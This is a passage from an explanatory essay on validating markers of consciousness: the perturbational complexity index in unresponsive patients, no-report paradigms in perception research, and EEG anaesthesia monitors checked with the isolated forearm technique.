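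In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020), Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues repeated the test on 24 patients in Moscow. They kept the cutoff at 0.31, and the two people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. The index was above the cutoff in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients. This was a fair test on new patients, but the group was not fully separate, since Silvia Casarotto was one of the two analysts.

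Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues also report in *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index* that every minimally conscious patient they tested scored in the conscious range on the index, although the patients' ordinary EEG was sometimes misleading. The review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* reports that a simplified version of the index, which needs fewer electrodes, had a sensitivity of 91.9%.

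All these figures measure sensitivity, and minimally conscious patients are classed as conscious based on their bedside behavior. None measures specificity in patients, because nobody has a group of awake, brain-injured people known to be unconscious. Vegetative patients can't serve as that group, because whether they are conscious is what the test is supposed to determine.

The nine high scorers are therefore hard to interpret. We can estimate how many of the 43 vegetative patients were conscious by correcting for the test's error rates, as in the earlier example of an imperfect standard. If the sensitivity is 94.7% and the false-positive rate is f, the share who were conscious is

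(9/43 − f) / (0.947 − f).

If f is 0, as in the benchmark, this gives 22%, or nine or ten patients. If f is 10%, it gives five or six patients, and if f is 21%, it gives none. The study's data fit all three values of f equally well.

If the four high-scoring unresponsive patients in Moscow were false positives, a slightly misplaced cutoff is unlikely to be the reason. They scored from 0.45 to 0.56, the seven low-scoring ones scored from 0.20 to 0.26, and nobody fell in between. All four would still have passed with a cutoff of 0.44, the lowest score among the waking volunteers of 2013, though only 5 of the 12 minimally conscious patients would have. The four patients' brains responded to the pulse in much the way that healthy, waking brains do, and the question is whether such a response can occur without consciousness.

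### Recovery as an outside check

Researchers can check the high scores by looking at what happened to the patients. Bayne and colleagues consider recovery of full consciousness a reasonable outcome to test against for them. The studies so far have used a less demanding outcome, improvement from a vegetative to a minimally conscious state.

| Study | Unresponsive patients with a high score | Outcome known | Improved |
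|---|---|---|---|
| Casarotto and colleagues | 9 of 43 | 8 | 6 |
| Sinitsyn and colleagues | 4 of 11 | 3 | 1 |

Together, 7 of 11 patients improved (64%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 85%). This rate is encouraging but means little without the recovery rate of patients who scored low. Sinitsyn and colleagues knew the outcome for none of their low-scoring unresponsive patients, and they say their data cannot properly test whether the index predicts recovery. The one high scorer in their study who improved was also the only unresponsive patient with a nearly normal resting EEG, so a simpler test would have singled out the same person. The highest scorer of the four, at 0.56, had not improved after six months.

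Even if patients with high scores recovered much more often than those with low scores, there would be two possible explanations. The high scorers might already be conscious, or their cortex might be in better condition, making consciousness more likely to return. A failure to recover is also ambiguous, because a patient could be conscious for years without regaining the ability to show it.

Perhaps for this reason, both studies suggest only that high scorers may have a *capacity* for consciousness, not that they were conscious during the test. Recovery at follow-up is better evidence of this capacity than of consciousness during the test. But the benchmark supports a claim about the patient's present state, because the researchers chose the cutoff by comparing people who were conscious at the time with people who were not. A healthy person in dreamless sleep has the capacity for consciousness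 and still scores low.

### Borrowing an accepted test

Covert command following has a different justification. Doctors take it as evidence of consciousness when a patient repeatedly squeezes a hand on request. Owen's patient could not squeeze a hand, but her brain responded when he asked her to imagine playing tennis. If following a command with the hand is evidence of consciousness, then following one in the imagination should be too. Bayne and colleagues call this the redeployment strategy, in which researchers defend a new test as a variant of one that people already accept.

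This argument needs evidence that the brain activity is a response to the command, not a cutoff from a benchmark of conscious and unconscious people. Researchers can record patients who have received no command, as in the study of EEG analyses described earlier, to see how often the method gives a false alarm. They can also say "tennis" in a sentence that asks for nothing, to find out whether the word alone sets off the activity. It also helps to know why the patient cannot move. According to the review of magnetic stimulation, scans of one patient with covert responses showed damaged connections between the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the areas that control movement.

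In the study by Bodien and colleagues, 25% of the patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside responded to them on the scan or EEG. Some of these patients had already shown signs of consciousness at the bedside, since some minimally conscious patients follow objects with their eyes but not commands.

The true share of patients who could follow commands may be far from 25%. If the test is no more sensitive in these patients than in those who responded at the bedside (38%), and gives false alarms in 5% of those who cannot follow commands, the correction used above implies that about 60% could follow them. But patients who are paralysed and otherwise largely intact might do as well as healthy volunteers, and with a sensitivity of 85% the estimate falls to 25%. We cannot determine the right sensitivity from the counts. It has to be measured in people whose abilities are already known,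 and they may differ from these patients.

Bayne and colleagues point out two limits of redeployment. First, it assumes that the bedside test works and gives no independent argument that following a command requires consciousness, although they doubt that anyone needs one. People sometimes follow commands during absence seizures, brief lapses in which they seem unaware. But it is unclear whether they are fully unconscious, and the commands involve well-practised movements such as walking, unlike imagining a tennis match for the first time in a scanner. Second, the argument only works for the kind of subject on whom people already accept the bedside test. A chatbot follows commands easily, but few people would count that as strong evidence that it is conscious.

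### The step from one population to another

Both methods assume that the marker is related to consciousness in the new population as it was in the old one. For the PCI, the critical part is

P(high score | unconscious, brain-injured) = P(high score | unconscious, healthy).

A detector can do well on the benchmark and still fail on patients. Almost everyone in deep sleep or under propofol has their eyes closed, so a detector that treated open eyes as a sign of consciousness would have a specificity close to 100% on the benchmark. But vegetative patients open their eyes every day, and if they are unconscious, the detector's specificity among them is close to zero while their eyes are open. Testing another thousand sleepers would not reveal this problem, because it occurs only in the patients.

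The PCI is a much better candidate than open eyes, since it gave low scores to most vegetative patients and high scores to dreamers. The most serious alternative is a detector of how well areas of the cortex communicate. In healthy people this communication breaks down in dreamless sleep and returns in dreams, so such a detector would have passed the benchmark too. But after an injury, communication might return before consciousness does, or without it.

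Some evidence suggests that the index responds to differences in communication within the brain among conscious people. The review of magnetic stimulation reports lower scores in people with schizophrenia, including those in their first episode, than in healthy volunteers. In a study of 33 stroke patients, the simplified index distinguished those who developed delirium from the rest with an AUROC of 0.943. These results show that the index measures something that varies for reasons other than whether a person is conscious. They do not show that the cutoff is wrong, because a score can be lower than usual and still be in the conscious range.

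Some theories of consciousness would make the rival explanation less of a concern. The PCI was inspired by integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain structure of causes and effects within a system. If that theory is correct, a brain whose areas interact in a rich enough way is conscious, even if it is injured. But Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously, and many of them require something more specific than rich interaction. The benchmark cannot show which theory is right, because a theory on which complex activity merely accompanies consciousness in healthy people predicts the same perfect score.

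Evidence about mechanisms is more useful. In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (2018), Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues examined why unresponsive patients score low. After the pulse, the patients' cortical neurons briefly fell silent, as they do in deep sleep, and this cut short the chain of activity that produces a high score. This suggests that low scores have the same cause in patients as in sleepers, which is a good reason to extend the test's negative verdicts to patients. One exception is a patient who dozes off during the test, because drowsiness can lower the score of someone who is conscious when awake. The finding gives less support to the positive verdicts, because it doesn't show whether the absence of this silence in high scorers is enough for consciousness.

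Casali and colleagues proposed another check, which is to measure the PCI in vegetative patients who respond to commands in a scanner. The two methods have different weaknesses. A deaf patient would fail the imagery test but could pass the PCI, and a poorly placed coil would affect only the PCI. If patients who follow commands covertly almost always scored high, that would be strong evidence that the PCI detects consciousness in unresponsive patients as well as in volunteers. It is not enough that the two methods give similar rates, 25% for covert commands and 24% for the PCI in the two studies combined, because they could be picking out different people. (Bayne and colleagues want to extend tests to infants, animals and eventually AI systems through rounds of comparisons like this.)

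But this comparison would again test only sensitivity. To learn about false positives, researchers need people with brain injuries who are known to be unconscious. The best candidates may be patients who have recovered enough to talk. Researchers could test them in deep sleep, then wake them immediately and ask what they had been experiencing. If those who reported nothing scored low despite extensive damage, injury alone would be unlikely to explain the high scores of unresponsive patients. This would still not test anyone who is awake but unconscious, though it would make the benchmark group more like the patients the test is meant for.

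## Removing the report from experiments on conscious perception

When researchers wake people up and ask what they were experiencing, the answers become the reference standard. But giving an answer also involves brain activity, because people have to recognise what they saw, remember it, decide what to say and say it. Researchers looking for the brain activity behind an experience may find the activity behind the answer instead.

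### The contrastive method

Most experiments on conscious perception use the contrastive method. Researchers show a volunteer the same faint picture many times, at the limit of visibility, so that the volunteer sees it on some trials and misses it on others. Since the picture never changes, any difference in brain activity between the two sets of trials should come from the experience. But the researchers can sort the trials only by asking the volunteer. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Consciousness, Big Science, and Conceptual Clarity* (2014), argues that the method therefore lumps the experience together with what he calls cognitive access, the processes that make a perception available for thought, decisions and speech. What the researchers measure is

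seen − unseen = experience + access and report + whatever made the picture visible on that trial.

The last term includes chance changes in attention or background brain activity just before the picture appears.

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether access is part of the experience. According to the global workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when networks in the frontal and parietal lobes broadcast it to the rest of the brain. According to sensory theories, activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain can be enough. Pictures that people report seeing activate frontal areas more than pictures they miss, as the workspace theory predicts, but reporting itself could produce the same difference.

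Block's example is a patient known as GK, whose brain injury made him miss objects on his left when there was also something on his right. When the neuroscientist Geraint Rees showed him a face on the left that he said he did not see, the part of his brain that processes faces responded almost as strongly as when he did report a face. GK may have had an experience that he did not know about, or no experience at all. To decide which, we would have to know whether the frontal activity that normally accompanies a report is part of the experience, and the contrastive method leaves that question open.

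### Reading the percept from the eyes

In a no-report paradigm, researchers use reports to validate another sign of what a person sees, and then stop asking for reports. The best-known example uses binocular rivalry. When each eye receives a different image and the two cannot merge, people see the images alternate every few seconds, although nothing on the screen changes.

In 2014 Frässle and colleagues studied binocular rivalry by showing one eye stripes drifting left and the other eye stripes drifting right. When a person sees leftward motion, their eyes slowly follow the stripes to the left and then jerk back, a movement called optokinetic nystagmus. The researchers first had observers report which direction they saw, and confirmed that the eye movements matched the reports. Pupil size gave them a second signal. They then scanned people's brains in an active condition, in which observers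 reported each switch, and a passive one, in which observers just watched and the researchers inferred the switches from their eyes. They also ran a "replay" condition, in which the image on the screen actually switched, and subtracted the activity it produced from the activity during rivalry.

*Introspection, attention or awareness?* (Zaretskaya and Narinyan, 2014) reports that frontal and parietal activity seemed to accompany perceptual switches with every kind of ambiguous image. But *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* says that nearly all the frontal activity linked to rivalry disappeared in the passive condition of Frässle and colleagues' experiment, while areas further back still responded. Frässle and colleagues concluded that the frontal areas were involved in introspection and reporting rather than perception.

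However, two frontal regions still showed significant activity during passive viewing, as Phillips notes in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* (2018). Later experiments on monkeys used electrodes in the brain, which are more sensitive than a scanner. According to Block's *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019), researchers could tell from prefrontal activity which image a monkey was seeing, even though nobody had trained the monkeys to report anything.

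### A signal calibrated by reports

The eye movements were accepted as a sign of experience because they agreed with reports, so the validation could not detect any experience that people did not report. If observers always had a faint experience of the losing image but never mentioned it, their reports and eye movements would still both indicate leftward motion. A detector of what people can report would therefore have passed the same validation as a detector of what they experience. A detector of unconscious motion processing might have passed too, since Block points out that rivalry can occur even between images that people cannot see.

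Reports probably miss something. In *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry*, Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues (2025) point out that standard experiments reduce a rich experience to a few predefined categories. Eye movements can sometimes provide more detail than a choice between left and right, because they also carry traces of brief mixtures of the two images. But researchers can interpret those traces only because people have described seeing mixtures.

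The eyes are also an imperfect substitute for reports. Zhang, Marshev and Brascamp (2025), in *The pupil response to perceptual switches*, used a sphere that seems to rotate first one way and then the other. Across observers, the switch rate measured from the eyes correlated at only 0.38 with the rate measured from key presses, although the two kinds of switch lined up well in time. The relationship also depends on the image. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry* notes that when the two eyes see patterns moving at right angles to each other, the eyes follow the average direction while the person sees only one of the two. With the images in *Neither the number of feature dimensions nor their task relevance* (2026), the expected eye movements did not clearly appear. Researchers therefore have to calibrate the signal separately for each type of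 image. They must also assume that it means the same thing once the task is removed, much as users of the complexity index assume that its cutoff carries over from volunteers to patients.

These problems are less serious for the question of whether frontal activity at a switch depends on having a task. For that, the eyes only have to mark roughly the same switches with and without reports, and people could confirm afterwards that their percepts had gone on alternating. Poor timing in the passive condition would have weakened the signal everywhere, yet the visual and parietal areas still responded. (A frontal response that was weak to begin with could still have dropped out of sight first.)

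### A brain wave that follows the task

The P3b is a positive voltage that electrodes near the top and back of the head pick up about 300 to 600 milliseconds after a stimulus. It is large when people report seeing the stimulus and small or absent when they do not, and workspace theorists proposed it as a signature of conscious perception.

In 2020 Michael Cohen, Michael Pitts and colleagues tested this with drawings of animals and objects that appeared for 33 milliseconds. On some trials, patterns called masks came immediately before and after the drawing and made it invisible. On others, a blank gap of 200 milliseconds separated the drawing from the masks, so the drawing was easy to see. In the first half of the experiment, volunteers ignored the drawings and counted occasional green circles. In the second half, they said after every trial whether they had seen an animal, an object or nothing.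 A second experiment dropped the masks and compared drawings with blank screens. The table shows the average voltage in the P3b period, in microvolts, for the 20 people analysed in each experiment.

| | Visible drawing | Masked drawing or blank screen |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, volunteers report | 7.98 | −0.43 |
| Masks, volunteers count circles | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| No masks, volunteers report | 6.55 | 1.78 |
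| No masks, volunteers count circles | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Visible drawings evoked a large P3b when the volunteers gave reports and none when they didn't. If the volunteers saw the drawings in both cases, the P3b cannot be necessary for seeing.

Overgaard and Fazekas had questioned this kind of assumption in 2016. To show that a person can have an experience without the P3b, researchers have to know that the person had one, and in a no-report condition they do not ask. Perhaps people who are busy counting circles do not see the drawings.

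Cohen and colleagues answered with evidence that did not depend on the P3b. When volunteers did report, they correctly identified 98% of the same kind of lightly masked drawings. After the counting task, volunteers took a surprise memory test on which drawings had appeared. They said yes to 86% of the visible ones, 4% of the masked ones and 3% of drawings they had never been shown. The 86% is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded people who did badly on this test. But volunteers still recognised 76% of the drawings in the second experiment, which excluded nobody for poor memory. They also said yes to 69% of the words that named the drawings, compared with 3% of other words, so they had probably taken in what the drawings showed.

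Each visible drawing in the first experiment appeared 30 times during the counting task, so someone could have recognised it later after noticing it only once or twice. This could explain the missing P3b only if people overlooked nearly all of those appearances. If they had noticed a quarter of them, and each had produced the usual P3b, the average difference between visible and masked drawings would have been about 2 microvolts. The measured difference was −0.5 microvolts, with a standard error of about 0.3.

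Recent studies support the same conclusion. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity* (2025) found that barely detectable touches produced about the same P3b when they were irrelevant to a task as when volunteers had no task at all. It also describes an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which volunteers had to match touches with visual signals, so the absence of a touch mattered as much as its presence. The P3b did not track conscious perception in that task, although it did when the task was to detect touches. This experiment complements the no-report experiments because it kept a task and removed only the difference in relevance.

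*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* (2026) used a video game to distract people from images in the background. According to *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, which describes the design, the images were faces and objects that appeared for a quarter of a second. On a third of the trials, the game prompted players to report what they had seen. The P3b came 300 to 500 milliseconds after the prompt, well after the image had gone. The researchers trained a classifier on these trials, then used it to estimate from brain activity whether players had seen the image on the other trials. The trials it labelled as seen contained two earlier brain responses but no P3b.

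Those two earlier responses are weaker evidence than they look. If the classifier relied on them to identify which images people had seen, they would appear in the trials it labelled as seen. The missing P3b does not have this problem, because nothing in the procedure would have removed a P3b.

The same approach has cast doubt on another marker, pupil dilation. Pupils dilate after a switch in how an observer sees an ambiguous image, and some researchers took this as a sign that the brain chemical norepinephrine helps to cause switches. Zhang and colleagues showed observers an ambiguous rotating sphere made of small triangles that occasionally flipped. Observers reported either changes in the sphere's rotation or the flips. Their pupils dilated after a change of rotation only when they had to report it.

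Some researchers still propose the P3b as a marker of conscious access, including in *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (2026). Access can mean that a perception is available for use or that the person is using it for a task. The P3b could still be a marker of use, but it is a poor marker of availability, because the volunteers who counted circles stored the meaning of many drawings without producing a P3b. As Cohen and colleagues stressed, this does not refute the workspace theory itself, because frontal networks might broadcast a perception without producing a P3b. Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026) write in *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* that it is still contested whether any late brain waves reflect complex conscious content independently of the task.

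### The bored monkey

Block accepts that reports distort the results but thinks removing them is not enough. An experiment isolates the basis of an experience only if nothing else changes when the experience does. A monkey that spends hours watching stripes drift up and down, with nothing to do but keep its eyes still, may well start thinking about which way they are going. Its thoughts would then change whenever its percept did. Since thinking involves the prefrontal cortex, researchers could infer the percept from prefrontal activity even if that activity contributed nothing to the experience.

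Daydreaming would not cause this problem, because it does not vary with the stripes. The objection also applies only when researchers find prefrontal activity. It does not weaken the P3b results, since volunteers who were free to think about the drawings still produced no P3b.

*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), a review of recordings from electrodes inside the human brain, notes that the no-report studies it covers separate experience from outward reports but not from silent judgements. The same problem applies to Cogitate, a large collaboration between supporters of rival theories. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), Cogitate's researchers could tell from prefrontal activity what category of image people were seeing, whether or not the category mattered to the task, but not which individual image it was. This may be because the prefrontal cortex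 contributes to conscious seeing, or because people silently thought "a face" when they saw one.

Experimenters cannot stop people from thinking, so Block proposes experiments in which people have no reason to think differently when the percept changes. His example is a rivalry experiment by Jan Brascamp and colleagues. Each eye saw a different set of moving dots, and every 300 milliseconds all the dots changed direction. When the two sets had different colours, people noticed the switches between eyes. When the colours matched, a switch looked like one more change of direction, and people could tell the two apart no better than chance. A scanner detected prefrontal activity during the noticeable switches but not during the unnoticeable ones.

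Brascamp and colleagues also needed independent evidence that the percept was switching in this experiment. If the two sets of dots had merged, there would have been no change of experience to study. They ran a separate test in which one eye saw more dots than the other, and people's estimates of density mostly matched what one eye was seeing rather than a mixture of the two.

The result is some evidence against a frontal basis for visual experience, but it is far from decisive. The two percepts differed only in fine details of the dots' motion, and a scanner may be too coarse to detect the corresponding prefrontal activity. Block accepts this and says that recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain could still support a frontal basis. His method is also specific to rivalry, and he leaves open how to extend it to other kinds of perception.

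### Experience without access

Phillips doubts that even a perfect version of these experiments would settle whether people can have experiences they cannot access. The view that they cannot, which he calls the access hypothesis, holds that a mental state is conscious only if its content is available, without further processing, for a wide range of tasks such as reporting, reasoning and acting.

He objects to the subtraction used by Frässle and colleagues. They wanted to know what causes a switch, so they subtracted any activity that also occurred when the image really changed. Suppose a frontal area has to produce 3 units of activity for anyone to see a new image. It would produce 3 units in both rivalry and replay, so the subtraction would leave 0, and the area would seem uninvolved even though nobody could see a new image without it.

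Comparing the two percepts directly would not solve the problem either. Frontal activity might be necessary for every experience and be the same for all of them, just as a radio needs the same power supply whichever station is playing.

Phillips's more general argument does not depend on the details of any experiment:

1. To study consciousness, researchers need some initial cases in which people are conscious of something and some in which they are not.
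2. They identify these cases by what people say or deliberately do.
3. Saying or deliberately doing something about a stimulus also shows access to it.
4. So all the initial conscious cases involve access, and all the initial unconscious cases lack it.
5. A marker of access would therefore fit these cases as well as a marker of experience.

In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the best evidence that volunteers saw the drawings was that they remembered them. That evidence was good enough to rule out the P3b as a requirement for seeing. But remembering a drawing also shows access to it, so the experiment cannot provide an example of experience without access.

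Block believes other experiments do. In one from Victor Lamme's laboratory, people see a circle of eight rectangles, then a grey screen, then a second circle, and have to say whether one rectangle has changed orientation. If a line marks that rectangle only when the second circle appears, people perform as though they had retained about four of the eight. If the line appears during the grey screen, even 1.5 seconds after the first circle has gone, they perform as though they had retained almost seven. People also say they go on seeing all or nearly all the rectangles. Block concludes that they experience more rectangles than they can access at once.

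Phillips accepts that the brain holds information about nearly seven rectangles but denies that this shows all of the information is conscious. The line may direct attention to an unconscious record, which only then affects what the person experiences. His criticism applies equally to evidence for the other side. When Ward and colleagues secretly rearranged the colours of letters that people were not attending to, nobody noticed. This could be because people had not experienced the individual colours, or because they had experienced every colour but not stored them for comparison.

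*Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) describes a recent experiment in which Amir and colleagues played a steady noise that people could report only once it had stopped. The experiment still does not show whether people heard the noise all along or their brains registered it unconsciously until the change drew their attention.

One reply is to look for the best explanation of many kinds of evidence together. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests collecting every plausible sign of consciousness and checking which ones tend to occur together. If they form two clusters, one might reflect experience and the other access. Phillips answers that defenders of the access hypothesis already have another name for the first cluster, "preconscious" processing, which is the processing of information that would become conscious if the person attended to it.

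This has already happened with brain waves. In hearing, as in vision, one wave linked to awareness comes early and another comes late. *Effects of a Manual Response Requirement on Early and Late Correlates* explains that on one theory, the early wave reflects experience and the late wave reflects access. On the workspace theory, the early wave is preconscious and the late wave reflects both experience and access. Pitts and colleagues avoid this dispute in *Isolating NCCs from neural correlates of report* by defining anything unreportable as preconscious. That makes their experiments easier to interpret but leaves Block's question unanswered.

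Phillips claims only that nobody yet knows how to answer the question, not that it is unanswerable. That seems right. The 2025 review likewise found that no-report experiments had had little effect on the debate.

The method works better for ruling out a proposed marker. Researchers need a confound they can vary and independent grounds for thinking the property stays the same. For example, they could check whether a lie test responds to anxiety by frightening people they know are telling the truth. The three lie tests in the earlier example, which agreed because they all detected anxiety, would fail. But the method can expose only the confounds researchers think to vary. It also cannot yet separate experience from access, because every generally accepted way of showing that someone had an experience also shows that they had access to it.

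## Checking anaesthesia monitors against patients who look unconscious but are not

Anaesthetists use muscle relaxants to paralyse patients so that a tube can pass into the windpipe and the body stays still during surgery. These drugs leave consciousness intact, so patients also need an anaesthetic, such as propofol, to make them unconscious. If the anaesthetic is too weak while the relaxant is working, the patient may be awake but unable to show it. Heart rate, blood pressure and tears are poor guides to whether this is happening, so companies sell monitors that estimate the patient's state from the EEG.

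### Unresponsiveness as the label

The best-known monitor computes the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that is higher when the patient is more awake. It calculates the index from the EEG, which electrodes on the forehead record. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. The formula is a commercial secret, as Pandit and Nimmo note in *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, a British study of patients who woke during operations.

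Researchers normally develop EEG measures of consciousness by comparing people who are awake with people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, object that this treats unresponsiveness as if it were unconsciousness. Early tests of the bispectral index also treated unresponsiveness this way. Kearse, Rosow and colleagues (1998), in *Bispectral Analysis of the Electroencephalogram Predicts Conscious Processing of Information*, examined whether the index tracked responses to commands as people went under propofol. *Bispectral Analysis Measures Sedation and Memory* describes a study in which researchers gave 72 volunteers rising doses of one of four drugs and compared the index with the volunteers' level of sedation and whether they remembered a picture or word.

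This is reasonable for people who can move. But the awake people in such comparisons also had active muscles, and the same electrodes pick up electrical signals from muscles in the face and scalp. A detector of muscle activity could therefore have done well too.

### Four labels for one monitor

A monitor might be meant to detect several things besides whether a patient responds. Connected consciousness is awareness of the surroundings, whether or not the person remembers it later. A dreaming patient is conscious but disconnected. Recall is what the patient can report after waking. WFSA, the world federation of anaesthesiologists' societies, notes that it usually takes a higher dose to make people unconscious than to stop them forming memories. At doses in between, patients can be awake and remember nothing. Iselin-Chaves, Flaishon and colleagues (1998) therefore looked for two values of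 the index, one at which half of their volunteers lost consciousness and one at which half failed to remember.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose anaesthetists check a monitor at 1,000 moments during surgery. Patients respond to a command at 50 of these moments, and the monitor gives an alarm, indicating consciousness, at 30 of them. Patients are aware of the room but do not respond at 20 moments (10 alarms), are dreaming at 100 (50 alarms), and are unconscious at the other 830 (80 alarms), which makes 170 alarms in total. Patients later remember five of the moments at which they responded, and the monitor gave an alarm at four of those.

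| What the monitor should detect | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a command | 60% | 85% | 18% |
| Awareness of the surroundings | 57% | 86% | 24% |
| Any consciousness, including dreams | 53% | 90% | 53% |
| An event the patient later remembers | 80% | 83% | 2% |

The monitor's readings are the same in every row, but depending on which row is used, someone could honestly report that it detects 80% of conscious moments or that it misses nearly half of them.

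### The isolated forearm technique

Anaesthetists can check whether a paralysed patient is aware by keeping one hand from being paralysed. They inflate a cuff on the arm to above the patient's arterial blood pressure, then inject the muscle relaxant into a vein elsewhere. The drug cannot reach the muscles beyond the cuff, so the patient can still move that hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze. If the hand moves, the anaesthetist gives a different command to check that the movement was a response. The arm needs its blood supply back after about 20 minutes. For longer operations, Pandit and Nimmo describe a version in which the anaesthetist releases the cuff and inflates it again before each new dose of relaxant.

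Two international studies used the technique in routine practice, just after the tube went in. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports that 12 of 260 adults (4.6%) responded, and that five of the 12 squeezed again to signal pain. None of the 253 patients questioned afterwards remembered anything from the surgery. *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2023) reports that 37 of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 (11%) responded, and that nearly half of those 37 indicated pain. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), nobody remembered the commands, although one participant clearly recalled the surgery.

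Lennertz and colleagues also checked whether patients were responding to the command or just to a voice, by sometimes speaking nonsense instead. Thirteen patients squeezed after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the opposite. If squeezing were unrelated to the words, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that patients understood the command. The four who squeezed only after nonsense are a good reason to require a second command.

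Older studies found far more responses. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, pooled 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded. Results ranged from none of 68 patients in one study to all 12 in another. Pandit and Nimmo suspect that some studies used lower doses than most anaesthetists would, so the 35% is a poor guide to ordinary surgery.

Researchers also disagree about what a squeeze means. In a published debate with Russell and Wang, Pandit argued that anaesthesia produces intermediate states, which he calls dysanaesthesia, in which a patient can respond to a voice yet be impaired enough for surgery to proceed. Russell and Wang replied that it is safer to treat every response as a sign of wakefulness. In both of the recent studies, close to half of the patients who responded signalled pain, which makes Pandit's view less comforting than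 it would be if they were indifferent to what was happening to them.

A patient who does not squeeze when asked may be unconscious, dreaming, or awake but unable to respond. Linassi and colleagues note that the forearm may be too weak, especially the non-dominant one. A frightened or confused patient might also hear the instruction but not follow it. If only 70% of aware patients manage to squeeze, an 11% response rate would mean that about 16% were aware. A single test after intubation also cannot show whether a patient becomes aware during the next two hours.

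The isolated forearm technique can prove a monitor wrong only when the monitor indicates unconsciousness. If the patient follows two different commands at that point, the monitor is wrong. If the monitor indicates consciousness and the hand stays still, either the monitor or the technique could be wrong.

### How the monitors compared

Flaishon, Windsor and colleagues (1997), in *Recovery of consciousness after thiopental or propofol*, gave 40 patients a single dose of anaesthetic, paralysed everything but one forearm, and asked them every 30 seconds to squeeze with that hand until they did. No patient with a bispectral index below 58 was conscious. This early result was encouraging, but the patients were not undergoing surgery during the test, each supplied only one response, and a failure that affects one in 20 patients could easily be missed in a sample of 40.

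Later studies during operations were much less favourable. Russell (2013), in *The ability of bispectral index to detect intra-operative wakefulness during total intravenous anaesthesia*, used propofol to keep the index between 55 and 60 in 22 women having major gynaecological surgery. Sixteen of them responded to commands, on 80 occasions in all. Russell's *The ability of bispectral index to detect intra-operative wakefulness during isoflurane/air anaesthesia* (2013) describes a similar study of 34 women given the gas isoflurane.

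| | Propofol | Isoflurane |
|---|---|---|
| Women who responded | 16 of 22 | 11 of 34 |
| Responses the index detected | 47 of 80 (59%) | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| Specificity | 85% | 69% |
| Alarms accompanied by a response | 18% | 3% |
| Women who recalled the surgery | 0 | 0 |

The missed responses are more reliable evidence than the false alarms. Some of the 220 apparent false alarms in the propofol study may have come from women who were aware but did not squeeze, or who were dreaming. Russell's study also tested the monitor under conditions that would be difficult for any index, because it held everyone between 55 and 60, close to the border between waking and sleeping. Patients held at 45 would probably have responded less often. Still, anaesthetists aim for a range that includes 55 to 60, and one response came at an index of 37.

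These data give a clue about what the index was measuring. The women in the propofol study squeezed during surgery at an estimated drug concentration of 2.0 micrograms per millilitre and opened their eyes afterwards at almost the same concentration, 2.1. They were responsive both times, but the median index was only 61 during the squeezes and 75 at eye opening. Pain relief and surgical stimulation had changed by the time they opened their eyes, and so had the paralysis, since a patient who opens her eyes has at least some working facial muscles.

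The cohort of 260 patients shows a similar overlap under ordinary care. Before intubation, depth monitor readings averaged 54 (SD 20) in patients who later responded and 42 (SD 14) in the rest. If the readings were roughly normally distributed, the AUROC was about 0.69 before intubation and about 0.65 after.

Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017) examined the EEG itself in 90 patients, some of them from the same project. Many anaesthetists take a frontal pattern of strong slow delta waves and alpha waves of about 10 cycles per second as a sign that the patient is unconscious. Gaskell and colleagues decided beforehand that one patient who answered a command while showing this pattern would refute the idea. They found three. Another three patients responded without the pattern, and none of the indices reliably separated responders from the rest. The three cases with the pattern show that it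 doesn't guarantee unconsciousness, but they are too few to show how often patients with the pattern are conscious, and it may still make awareness less likely.

### Paralysing people who are awake

The most direct way to test whether a monitor depends on muscle activity is to paralyse someone who is wide awake. Messner, Beese and colleagues (2003) did this in *The bispectral index declines during neuromuscular block in fully awake persons*. They gave three volunteers muscle relaxants and no other drug, and all three stayed fully conscious throughout. In the one volunteer who was completely paralysed, the bispectral index fell to 33, and to 9 when the experiment was repeated. In the other two, who were only partly paralysed, it fell to 64 and 57. The index rose again as the volunteers' facial muscles recovered.

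In 2015 Peter Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten volunteers with newer versions of the monitor and two different relaxants. Linassi and colleagues report that the index fell as low as 44. Schuller's group tested other brands by playing the recorded EEGs into the machines, so they did not need to paralyse anyone again. *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2023) reports that the main Entropy index dropped below 60, a level that normally indicates anaesthesia, in 17 of 19 trials. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) reports that the Conox's consciousness index did the same in 15 of 19.

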